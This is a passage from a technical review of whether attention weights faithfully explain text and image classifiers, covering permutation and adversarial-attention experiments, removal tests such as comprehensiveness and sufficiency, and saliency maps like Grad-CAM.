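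The fixed limit of 0.01 on the change in probability makes the search much easier for confident predictions. At a probability of 0.5, the logit can move by only 0.04, while at 0.998 it can fall by 1.8 or rise by any amount. A classifier with probabilities near 0 or 1 will therefore seem to have more interchangeable weights than one with less extreme probabilities, even if the logits of both respond equally strongly to the weights.

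### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted one part of the case against attention, the weak correlation between attention weights and other measures of importance. They disputed the conclusions that Jain and Wallace drew from changing the weights, and proposed a test for each objection:

| Claim by Jain and Wallace | Objection by Wiegreffe and Pinter | Test |
|---|---|---|
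| Shuffling barely changes the output, so the weights don't explain it | The task may not need attention in the first place | Train the classifier with equal weights |
| Very different weights give the same prediction | The search detaches the weights from the network that computes them, and starts afresh for every text | Train a complete second model with different attention |
| The alternatives are equally good explanations | They may say less about which words matter | Guide a simpler model with each set of weights |
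| The alternatives are far from the original weights | Ordinary retraining may change the weights just as much | Train again from other random starting points |

They also attributed this result to the binary output, a single number that many different sets of weights can produce. Shuffling the weights had changed the output much more in question answering on news articles, where the output isn't a single number.

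### Equal weights

In the first test, Wiegreffe and Pinter set all the attention weights in a text to the same value and compared this classifier with the usual one. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive texts that the classifier finds. A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1.

| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights |
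|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Learned attention improves classification most on the clinical notes and hardly at all on the news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the two news datasets are not useful for testing whether attention explains a classifier's decisions, so they dropped both. They kept SST as a borderline case.

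This is a good reason not to generalise from AG News, but it doesn't show that the heatmaps of a classifier already trained on AG News are reliable. If shuffling that classifier's attention weights leaves its output unchanged, the highlighted words are not the reason for its decisions, whether or not the task needed attention. The control is also better evidence about the task than about any particular classifier. An LSTM trained with equal weights can learn to compensate for the missing attention by spreading the decisive information over many positions. An LSTM trained with attention may depend on its weights even if another network could do the task without them.

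Classifiers with learned and equal weights can also perform alike because the learned weights were already almost equal. *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* (2026) reports that using equal weights in both training and testing changed the average performance of brain-signal classifiers by at most 0.36 points. The entropy of the learned weights, which measures how evenly they are spread, was above 99.8% of its maximum, so an explanation based on them could show very little.

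### A jointly trained adversary

To answer the charge that the alternative weights belong to no real model, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained one. Their adversary has the same architecture as the original classifier but its own encoder, attention and output layer. Training minimises

$$\text{TVD}(p', p) - \lambda \sum_i a'_i \ln\frac{a'_i}{a_i}$$

over the training texts, where $p$ and $a$ belong to the original and $p'$ and $a'$ to the adversary. TVD is total variation distance. The second term rewards the adversary for attention that differs from the original's, and λ sets the size of that reward. A single set of parameters now has to produce the alternative weights for every text in the dataset.

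With λ at zero, the adversary for IMDb became a close copy of the original model, with an average divergence of 0.04 between the two sets of attention weights. Raising λ to 0.0008 increased the divergence to 0.41, while the average change in probability rose only from 0.011 to 0.014, and F1 was 0.906. At 0.001, the divergence was 0.62, close to the maximum, with a change in probability of 0.022 and an F1 of 0.905. On SST, the attention weights could also take almost any values with little effect on the predictions. On diabetes, a divergence of 0.41 did not lower F1, but at a divergence of 0.65, F1 had dropped from 0.775 to 0.690.

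Wiegreffe and Pinter say that the original search considerably exaggerated how easily the weights can change, since it reached larger divergences in attention than their trained adversary for the same change in output. In an IMDb review with the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the search put all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary gave several words more than 0.1 each. But their own IMDb results largely support the original claim, because they show that a complete, accurate classifier can make nearly the same predictions with mostly different attention.

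### Guiding a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter then asked whether the adversary's weights are as informative about the words as the originals. They built a simpler classifier that processes each word on its own, without an LSTM, and imposed a fixed set of attention weights on it during training and testing. If the weights favour words that reveal the class, the simpler classifier should do well. Its F1 scores were:

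| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simpler model performed better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself. On IMDb, the original weights made it as good as the full LSTM classifier. It scored 0.700 with the adversary's weights, far below the 0.863 it scored with equal weights. So the original weights are not arbitrary and carry information about words that a different model can use.

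On the anaemia dataset, the original and adversarial weights performed equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the data, which are skewed towards positive cases that tend to contain a few indicative words. The adversarial weights could not diverge as far from the originals on this dataset (0.58, against more than 0.61 on the others), and they remained useful.

A good score in this test shows that the attended words help *another* classifier predict the label, but it doesn't prove faithfulness. The LSTM might give a high weight to the position of an informative word while basing its output on other information, from the surrounding text, that the vector at that position carries.

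### AtteFa, a score based on the adversary

Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, turned the adversary into a score between 0 and 1 called AtteFa, short for attention faithfulness. They first train an ordinary classifier, then an adversary with the same architecture. Instead of tuning λ, they rescale the change in output and the divergence of the weights so that each runs from 0 to 1, and train the adversary to minimise the first minus the second. When its results on the test texts stop improving, they compute

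$$\text{AtteFa} = \min\left(\frac{\text{TVD}/0.5}{\text{JSD}/0.693},\ 1\right)$$

Their classifier has a single output, and they define its TVD as half the change in probability, so the numerator is the average change in probability. On IMDb, the LSTM adversary changed the probability by 0.076 on average and reached a divergence of 0.691, almost the maximum. This gives a score of 0.08. A low score means that attention can be very different while the predictions stay nearly the same.

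Amini and Kosseim compared the LSTM with a non-contextual encoder, and trained each adversary from nine random starting points. They also made up sentiment datasets in which they could control the number of informative words. Each synthetic review has 50 to 100 words, of which a set number are positive or negative words that match the label, and the rest are all the word "something". The average scores were:

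| Dataset | LSTM encoder | Non-contextual encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Anaemia | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| SST | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| IMDb | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| AG News | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Synthetic, 1 sentiment word | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| Synthetic, 2 sentiment words | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Synthetic, 10 sentiment words | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Synthetic, 25% sentiment words | 0.00 | 0.27 |
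| Synthetic, 50% sentiment words | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Synthetic, 75% sentiment words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the non-contextual encoder, the score falls from 0.82 to almost 0 as reviews contain more sentiment words. Moving attention away from a review's only informative word loses that word's information, but when three quarters of the words carry the same information, attention can shift among them without losing it.

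The LSTM has lower scores on every real dataset. Amini and Kosseim attribute this to the LSTM's ability to move information between positions. For example, in "football is life", the LSTM can carry the topic from "football" to "is", and the attention can then go to "is" instead of "football".

The exact values are harder to interpret. When the non-contextual adversary got a score of about 0.5 on the synthetic reviews, it had usually stopped working as a classifier. With five sentiment words per review, for example, seven of the nine adversaries had an F1 of 0. Their attention was almost as far from the original's as it could be, and their probabilities were off by about 0.49. On IMDb, the non-contextual adversaries had an average F1 of 0.16. The score of 0.38 therefore comes from an extreme case, and doesn't rule out an adversary with moderately different attention and good predictions.

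Averaging over starting points can also mislead. With 25% sentiment words, five of the nine runs scored between 0.47 and 0.50 and the other four scored below 0.005, so the average of 0.27 is far from every score. The four successful adversaries are enough to show that the weights can change freely on that dataset, because the other five runs just failed to find a solution. The lowest score would be a better summary than the mean.

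The diabetes score averages over both classes, which behaved very differently in the permutation test. Four fifths of the test summaries are negative, so the score mostly reflects negative decisions, for which the weights hardly matter. Amini and Kosseim warn that the score also depends partly on how well the original classifier performs. They don't expect it to work for classifiers with several attention heads, because an adversary could swap the heads around and appear to have changed its attention.

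### What alternative weights prove

The LSTM's score of 0.03 on reviews with a single sentiment word shows that a different LSTM could make the same predictions as the original classifier in another way. But the score would be just as low if the original classifier put all its attention on the sentiment word and based its output entirely on it, which shows the limits of the argument from alternatives.

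*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) provides evidence that the adversary does take another route. They trained Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary on all seven binary tasks and compared attention with mutual information, which measures how much information a vector carries about the output. To estimate it, they ranked the vectors in each text by attention weight and pooled vectors of the same rank across texts. For the ordinary LSTM classifier, the ranking by attention almost matched the ranking by mutual information. Their measure of agreement, a version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to mismatches near the top, averaged 0.92 over their tasks. In the adversaries, it was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower than in the ordinary classifiers.

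The adversary's attention thus still goes to vectors that carry the relevant information. Yet the adversary's weights were far worse guides for the simpler model than the original weights on every dataset except anaemia, and worse even than equal weights on SST and IMDb. Most likely, the adversary's LSTM has moved the information to different vectors, and its attention has shifted to them. If so, each model's weights may describe its own vectors reasonably well, even though the two heatmaps highlight different words.

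Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis connects the output with the vectors, not with the words. It also pools many texts, so it can't show whether the top word in any single text influenced the output. The output may also be predictable from a vector that doesn't influence it.

The alternative weights confirm that the predictions don't determine the weights, as the counting argument implied. To show that a classifier's weights misrepresent its own decisions, an experiment has to test that same classifier. The shuffles are better evidence of this than the search, because random shuffles show what normally happens, while a search has to find only one exception among infinitely many weightings and usually will. If one word holds most of the attention and the logit stays the same whichever word gets that share, that word didn't determine the classifier's decision.

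Jain and Wallace found many texts where the attention weights didn't seem to matter, though saturation leaves some doubt about this result. The weights did matter for the diabetes predictions. The evidence supports distrusting an LSTM's attention weights by default, especially when a text has many interchangeable clues, but it doesn't show that every heatmap is wrong.

### Interventions in transformers

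Recent experiments with transformers repeat the equal-weights result for sentiment. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained a transformer whose attention weights were random numbers, fixed from the start and the same for every text. It classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative with 92.6% accuracy, compared with 90.6% for a standard transformer. But when the task was finding the value paired with a given key in a list of up to 30 pairs, accuracy fell from 100% to 11%. Dong and colleagues conclude that the sentiment of a review depends largely on its words taken together, whereas retrieval requires attention that depends on the input. They suggest using random attention to test which kind a given task is.

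A less drastic intervention gave a similar result. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) picked the heads whose attention varied least between inputs and replaced their weights with a fixed average pattern halfway through training. They then trained the models further on specific tasks. On the two-class version of SST, accuracy was 86.4% with ordinary attention, 86.5% with a quarter of the heads fixed and 86.8% with half of them fixed. On a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. All these differences are within experimental noise.

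Li and colleagues also varied when they made the replacement, which bears directly on the equal-weights control. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Fixing a quarter of the heads between 25% and 60% of the way through training increased perplexity by about 0.7%, while fixing them after training increased it by 8.2%. The task was text prediction, not classification, but the results show how much a network can compensate when training continues. Good performance after retraining without learned attention is therefore weak evidence that the original model did not use its learned attention.

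Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head of four already trained language models. Predictions did not improve significantly in GPT-2 or in a LLaMA model with about 1 billion parameters. In OPT, gains at short distances between words and losses at longer ones roughly cancelled out. A LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters got worse, though on only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such words matter for what their vectors contain, not for how much attention they receive.

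This appears to agree with the permutation results, but the intervention was small. Dangal and Shakya checked its effect on attention at only one distance, where attention to the chosen words rose by 16 to 24% (in OPT, from 0.0113 to 0.0131). Jain and Wallace, by contrast, moved most of a text's attention at once. A shift of about 0.002 could leave the output unchanged even in a model that depends heavily on its attention weights.

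The transformer experiments show that sentiment classifiers often need little or no learned attention, but the retrieval task shows that this isn't true of every task. None of the experiments involved shuffling a trained binary transformer's attention weights text by text, so they don't show whether its largest weights fall on the words that determine its decision.

Many researchers have switched off whole heads instead. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* reviews this work and reports that the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important. Researchers could remove some prominent heads with negligible effect. The paper adds that such results can be hard to interpret, because if two heads do the same work, removing only one changes little even though removing both changes a lot. Experiments that delete words have the same problem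 when several words provide the same evidence.

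## Experiments that remove words from text classifiers

A removal test deletes words from the text instead of changing the attention weights. Readers usually take a highlighted word to mean that the classifier would have answered differently without it, and deleting the word comes closer to testing that.

### How removal tests work

The simplest removal test is leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time. If $x$ is the text and $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$, the effect of the word is

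$$\Delta_i = |p(x) - p(x_{-i})|$$

Kendall's τ then measures how closely the ranking of words by effect matches their ranking by attention weight. The classifier has to run $n + 1$ times for a text of $n$ words.

The decision-flip test removes words one by one, starting with those ranked as most important, until the predicted class changes. The score is the share of words removed, so a lower score means a better ranking. The test can also start with the lowest-ranked words, as in *Contrast-CAT* (2025), and a better ranking should then preserve the decision for longer.

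Comprehensiveness and sufficiency evaluate a set of words $R$, such as the tenth of the text with the most attention. DeYoung and colleagues introduced this pair of measures for text explanations in 2020. In the notation of Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, slightly adapted, they are

$$\text{comp}(R) = p_c(x) - p_c(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{suff}(R) = p_c(x) - p_c(x^{R})$$

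where $x^{\setminus R}$ is the text without the words in $R$, $x^{R}$ contains only those words, and $p_c$ is the probability of the class that the classifier chose for the full text. High comprehensiveness means that the classifier needed the words. Low sufficiency means that the words are enough by themselves. Both measures range from −1 to 1. DeYoung and colleagues also averaged them over several set sizes, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%.

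The invented review "overlong but superb" has a probability of 0.65 of being positive. If the encoder is non-contextual, so that removing a word only redistributes its attention, the scores for each single word are:

| Word in $R$ | Attention weight | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability of it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| but | 0.6 | 0.78 | −0.13 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
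| superb | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.95 | −0.30 |
| overlong | 0.1 | 0.76 | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.63 |

For a single word, leave-one-out is the absolute value of comprehensiveness, so it ranks "superb" first, "but" second and "overlong" third. Without the minus sign, it doesn't show that the classifier becomes more confident when "but" or "overlong" is removed. In the decision-flip test, removing words in order of attention weight removes "but" first, which doesn't change the decision, and then "superb", which does. The decision therefore flips after two thirds of the review is removed, compared with one third if "superb" is removed first. "Superb" also has the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Its sufficiency is negative because the classifier is more confident when given that word alone than when given the whole review.

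Some researchers use the names "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency" for different quantities. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), comprehensiveness is 1 if removing the words changes the predicted class, and sufficiency is 1 if keeping only those words preserves it. Higher sufficiency is therefore better, and keeping only "but" gets a perfect score because the classifier still predicts "positive" at a probability of 0.55. The paper also removes the same number of tokens for every explanation of a given text, because a longer explanation could otherwise score better just by removing more.

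### Correlations with leave-one-out and gradients

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures of importance on their seven binary tasks. One was leave-one-out. The other was the gradient, which they computed with the attention weights held fixed. The table shows the average τ for texts of class 0 and class 1, in that order:

| Dataset | Gradients, LSTM | Gradients, non-contextual encoder | Leave-one-out, LSTM |
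|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| IMDb | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Drug reaction tweets | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.29, 0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| AG News | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Anaemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |

For the LSTM on IMDb, attention and gradients rank about 68% of word pairs in the same order (τ = 0.37), compared with 50% expected by chance. Attention and leave-one-out agree on about 65%. These correlations are weak, but they were statistically significant in at least 98% of IMDb reviews. With the non-contextual encoder, attention and gradients agree on about 83% of pairs.

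The theory predicts this improvement because, when each vector depends on only one word, the attention weight is a factor in both the gradient and the effect of removing that word. Jain and Wallace report that the correlation with leave-one-out was also higher for the non-contextual encoder, by about 0.375 on average.

Noise from words that hardly matter is unlikely to be the main cause of attention's low correlations with gradients and leave-one-out, because it should also have lowered the correlation between those two measures. Jain and Wallace found that the two measures correlated better with each other than attention did with either, by more than 0.2 on average.

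However, τ barely reflects the few words that stand out in a heatmap. In a text of $n$ words, each word belongs to only $2/n$ of the pairs. Moving the most attended word in an average IMDb review from first place to last would therefore change τ by no more than 0.02. A classifier could have a τ of 0.37 whether its most attended word always has the largest effect or never does. A single decisive word barely affects a correlation over nearly 2,000 words, which may explain why the diabetes classifier's τ with leave-one-out was lower for positive cases (0.38) than for negative ones (0.44), even though shuffling the attention had large effects only on the positive cases.

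### How soon the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the top of the ranking directly. Their classifiers were not binary. One task was to assign Yahoo Answers questions to ten topics, and the others were to predict review ratings, with ten possible ratings on IMDb and five on Amazon and Yelp. Some of the models had one attention layer over all the words. Others pooled words into sentences and then sentences into a document, and for these Serrano and Smith tested only the attention over sentences.

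Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, leaving the text and all vectors unchanged. This tests whether attention correctly ranks the vectors it pools, which they describe as the lowest standard attention might be expected to meet. If attention misranks the vectors, it probably misranks the words too, though it could misrank the words even if it ranked the vectors correctly.

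In the first experiment, they removed either the item with the largest weight or another item chosen at random. The results for the sentence-level models with a recurrent encoder (a network of the same family as the LSTM) were as follows, in percent of test texts:

| Dataset | Only the top item flips the decision | Only the random item does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
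| IMDb | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

Removing the most attended sentence changed the decision in 9 to 14% of texts, compared with 2 to 5% for a random sentence. Attention is better than chance at finding influential sentences, but the top sentence is rarely decisive. This surprised Serrano and Smith, because their texts averaged only 4 to 16 sentences. They suggest that several sentences often contain enough evidence for the same decision. Changes might be even rarer in a binary classifier, since a drop from eight stars to seven counts as a change when there are ten ratings.

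They also measured how much the output probabilities changed, not just whether the decision flipped. Removing the item with the highest attention weight nearly always had a larger effect than removing a random one, and the exceptions were mostly cases where the two weights were nearly equal. But even when the highest weight exceeded the random item's by 0.4, the two effects were often almost equal.

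In the second experiment, Serrano and Smith removed one item after another until the decision flipped. They compared four orders: by attention weight, at random, by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight, and by that gradient times the weight. The attention order often needed fewer removals than the random order, but the gradient order usually needed fewer still. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Multiplying the gradient by the weight often saved a few more removals.

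In a binary classifier with a linear output, the two better orders would amount to ranking inputs by score and by contribution, so they start with the inputs that support the decision. An order based on attention alone also removes inputs that oppose the decision, and removing those strengthens it and delays the flip. Attention therefore does poorly partly because it lacks polarity, which the tests on image classifiers cover separately.

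The results again depended heavily on the encoder. In the word-level models with a recurrent encoder, Serrano and Smith often had to remove most of a text's items before the decision changed, whatever order they removed them in. Decisions changed much sooner when the encoder combined each word only with its close neighbours, and even sooner without an encoder. Without an encoder, ranking items by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better, although ranking by the product of the two was still often best. The differences between encoders suggest that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few words over many vectors, so no short list of vectors can explain the decision.

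The experiment can show that attention is worse than another ranking, but not how much worse it is than the best possible one. To find the smallest set of items that flips a decision, Serrano and Smith would have had to try every combination, which is impossible for long texts. They also left out texts whose decision did not change even after they had removed every item.

### Removal tests on transformers

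Eggen and colleagues ran removal tests on BERT models fine-tuned for two binary tasks, SST and IMDb. They either masked the top 10, 20 and 50% of tokens or kept only those, and averaged the changes in output. They compared attention with other methods, including SHAP, which estimates each token's Shapley value by running the classifier on many partly masked copies of the text. SHAP did well on every dataset, and methods that used only attention weights did notably worse.

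They also multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, set negative gradients to zero, and averaged the result over all layers and heads. For attention from the special token whose vector BERT uses for classification, this method did about as well as SHAP, within statistical uncertainty. It needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SHAP needs many forward passes. As in Serrano and Smith's experiments, the attention weights alone lacked information about how the output responds to each weight.

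Earlier evidence is consistent with this. DeYoung and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP give more comprehensive explanations than attention does, according to *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies how deleting attention layers from language models affects explanations.

*Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (Firmawan and Darnoto, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, but it has serious weaknesses. Firmawan and Darnoto fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa on IMDb and on a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech or not. For 200 texts from each dataset, they masked the one, three or five tokens that SHAP or attention ranked highest and measured the average absolute change in the classifier's confidence. Masking SHAP's top tokens had the larger effect in all 24 comparisons. On IMDb, masking the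 top five tokens changed the confidence by 38 to 49 percentage points for SHAP, depending on the model, and by 26 to 33 for attention. On the hate speech dataset, the corresponding ranges were 30 to 40 for SHAP and 20 to 25 for attention.

SHAP had an advantage in this test because it selects tokens by how masking them changes the classifier's confidence, which is nearly what the test measures. Attention was also at a disadvantage because Firmawan and Darnoto used only the last layer's weights, which apply to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. They trained each model once and reported no error bars. They didn't include a random ranking, so the results can't show whether attention was better than chance. Because they used absolute changes in confidence, a token counts as important even if masking it raises the classifier's confidence.

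The hate-speech results are also questionable. All four models were 85.1 to 91.3% accurate, but labeling every tweet "not hate" would be 94.2% accurate because only 5.8% of the tweets are hate speech. For the best model, Firmawan and Darnoto also report an F1 of 89.8%, which they describe as the average over the two classes. With 91.3% accuracy and so few hate-speech tweets, that average could not exceed about 76%, so either the metric or the mix of test tweets must differ from their description. The IMDb results agree with those of Eggen and colleagues about which method is better, but the size of the gap isn't reliable, and the hate-speech results add little evidence.

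### Texts unlike the training data

Removing words creates texts unlike those the classifier saw in training. Bastings and Filippova warn that the probability may then drop because the text is strange rather than because an important word is missing, and *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) raises the same problem. Sufficiency is especially prone to it because keeping the top tenth of an average IMDb review leaves about 18 scattered words. The classifier's probability for such a fragment may also be badly calibrated, which matters for the recalibration experiments.

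No way of removing a word is neutral. Deleting it shortens the text and brings its neighbours together, while replacing it with a mask token or a vector of zeros keeps its place but makes the input artificial. Another option is to average the output over natural texts that share the remaining words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that this keeps the inputs realistic but requires estimating which words would normally appear in the gap. This averaging gives the same answer as filling the gap independently of the remaining words only if the features are statistically independent, and words in a sentence are not.

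Serrano and Smith reduced the problem by changing only the pooling step and rescaling the weights. Without rescaling, the pooled vector would have shrunk towards zero, which never happened in training. But the average of a few remaining vectors may still be unusual.

Removing the same number of randomly chosen words also produces an odd text, so it serves as a partial control. If removing the words with the most attention changes the output more than removing random words does, the oddness of the text is less likely to be the whole explanation. The control is only partial because deleting a verb or a "not" may make a sentence odder than deleting an adjective.

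### Importance measures that disagree

A low correlation with gradients or leave-one-out is evidence against attention only if those methods measure importance well, and Jain and Wallace acknowledged that neither is ground truth. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Order in the Court* by comparing several methods with each other, including LIME, Integrated Gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one) and DeepLIFT (which traces differences from a blank input back through the network). They used 500 texts from each of five datasets, two of which were the binary sentiment sets SST and IMDb.

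For the LSTM classifiers, the methods other than attention had an average τ of 0.43 with each other and 0.18 with attention. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, they averaged 0.11 with each other and 0.17 with attention. Neely and colleagues combined DistilBERT's attention across layers by rollout. On IMDb, LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT each agreed more with this combined attention than with either of the other two. By the logic of the correlation test, at most one of these methods could explain DistilBERT well.

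Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using agreement as a test of quality. Without a known correct ranking, a correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar. They add that many different rankings may describe a complex model equally well, because any ranking captures only a small part of its behaviour. Still, their results for LSTMs support Jain and Wallace's observation that attention is the outlier. This does not hold for DistilBERT, where no method agrees much with the rest.

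The disagreement extends beyond text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a study of six explanation methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It also cites a proof that no method of this kind can satisfy every property on a short list of reasonable ones, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

### Criteria that rank the same explanations differently

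Removal tests avoid the need for a second importance measure, but they can disagree with one another. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a classifier that has four input features, which one can think of as words. The predicted class has a probability of 1 when all four words are present, and adding a word never lowers it. Three explanations each name two words:

| Words named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
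|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Words 3 and 4 score best on comprehensiveness, because the probability falls to 0.05 without them. Words 2 and 3 score best on sufficiency, because they alone give a probability of 0.35, compared with 0.30 for words 3 and 4. Leave-one-out measures the effect of each word separately, so it doesn't show how words work together. Removing one word at a time lowers the probability by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, which ranks words 1 and 2 highest. That pair scores worst on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

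The criteria also rank words differently in "Overlong but superb". As a one-word explanation, "overlong" has better comprehensiveness than "but" (−0.11 against −0.13) and much worse sufficiency (0.63 against 0.10). The criteria can also diverge when a text repeats its evidence. If a review consists of three words that each have an input score of 3, removing any one or two of them leaves the logit at 3. Each word then has a comprehensiveness of 0, which suggests that it doesn't matter, and a sufficiency of 0, which means that it fully supports the decision by itself.

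Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not measurement errors. The term "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation should show about the model, and each criterion defines this differently. Comprehensiveness is the appropriate test if a highlighted word is supposed to be necessary for the decision, and sufficiency is appropriate if the word is supposed to be enough on its own. Attention heatmaps rarely come with either claim, so a developer who reports only one of the two scores has chosen the claim after the fact.

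The proof shows that reversals are possible, but not that they are common. Eggen and colleagues tested each method on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, which checks whether the top 20% of tokens reproduce the original decisions. Each method's results were broadly consistent across the three measures, and attention without gradients did poorly on all of them.

### Conclusions that hold up

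Serrano and Smith's result holds even if gradients are an imperfect measure of importance. If removing three items in gradient order flips a decision that still stands after removing ten in attention order, then there was a smaller decisive set that the attention order missed. Serrano and Smith also used the same kind of removal for both orders. Their result is good evidence that attention weights alone often miss the inputs that keep a decision in place, although it comes from classifiers with five or ten classes rather than two.

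Eggen and colleagues extend the conclusion to binary transformer classifiers. SHAP may have done well there partly because it uses masking itself, but combining attention with gradients involves no masking and still did much better than attention alone. The unfamiliar inputs that masking creates could have affected the exact scores, but they don't readily explain why the same kind of masking would favour one ranking so consistently.

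Attention weights do much better on these tests with a non-contextual encoder, both in correlations on binary tasks and in decision flips on tasks with more classes, and the algebra explains why. An attention heatmap from an LSTM or a transformer therefore needs more supporting evidence than one from a classifier that processes each word separately.

Other methods disagree just as much in transformers, so the correlations alone don't justify rejecting attention there. We also can't tell from them how often the most highlighted word is wrong, because τ gives that word so little influence. Attention was often better than a random order at finding words whose removal flips a decision, so the removal tests don't establish that it is useless.

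Bastings and Filippova conclude from this kind of evidence that a developer who wants to know which words mattered to an output can use a method designed for that purpose. Computing a gradient takes one backward pass and a few lines of code, and it covers the whole path from the words to the output, while an attention weight covers only one step. They don't endorse any particular method, and they accept that attention may suit other purposes, such as helping people complete a task faster. For a single disputed decision, deleting the highlighted word and running the classifier again takes even less computation than a gradient and shows whether the decision changes.

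## Tests on image classifiers

Researchers have also run removal tests on images, deleting patches or pixels instead of words. The results are easy to misread because papers on image classifiers use the word "attention" for three different things, one of which doesn't involve attention weights.

### Pooling weights, self-attention and saliency maps

In pathology, attention weights are usually pooling weights, one for each patch of a tissue slide. A pretrained network normally encodes each patch separately, so the encoder is non-contextual and the theory of attention pooling applies almost unchanged.

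In a vision transformer, attention means self-attention among patches. The network adds an extra vector, the class token, to the patch vectors, and the output layer computes the decision from that token. A common version cuts an image of 224×224 pixels into 196 patches and has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 sets of attention weights from the class token to the patches. A single attention map must select from these or combine them. Eggen and colleagues found that the class token attends almost equally to all patches in early layers and concentrates on a few only in deeper layers. The deeper layers, which give the clearest maps, are also where a vector corresponds least to its own patch.

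A saliency map, by contrast, is the result of a calculation on a finished classifier, which needn't contain an attention mechanism. Grad-CAM, the most common method, starts from the feature maps of a convolutional network. Each feature map $A^k$ is a grid of $H \times W$ numbers that records how strongly the network detected pattern $k$ at each position. Grad-CAM computes

$$w_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad G = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k\Bigr)$$

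where $z$ is the logit of the class to be explained. Patterns that raise the logit add to the map $G$ wherever they occur. The numbers $w_k$ are weights on patterns, not on places, and they come from gradients.

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested five kinds of "attention" map on a bird classifier. None of the maps showed attention weights, because the classifier was VGG-16, a convolutional network without an attention mechanism. The maps came from Grad-CAM, its predecessor CAM, LIME, LRP and a gradient method called SmoothGrad. Akula and Zhu divided 180 people with no background in computer vision into nine groups. Eight groups saw different kinds of explanation, and one saw only the classifier's predictions. The participants then guessed which images the classifier would get right. The five groups that saw these maps did not do significantly better than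 the group without explanations. People did better with some other kinds of explanation, such as a description of what would have to change in the image for the classifier to choose another bird.

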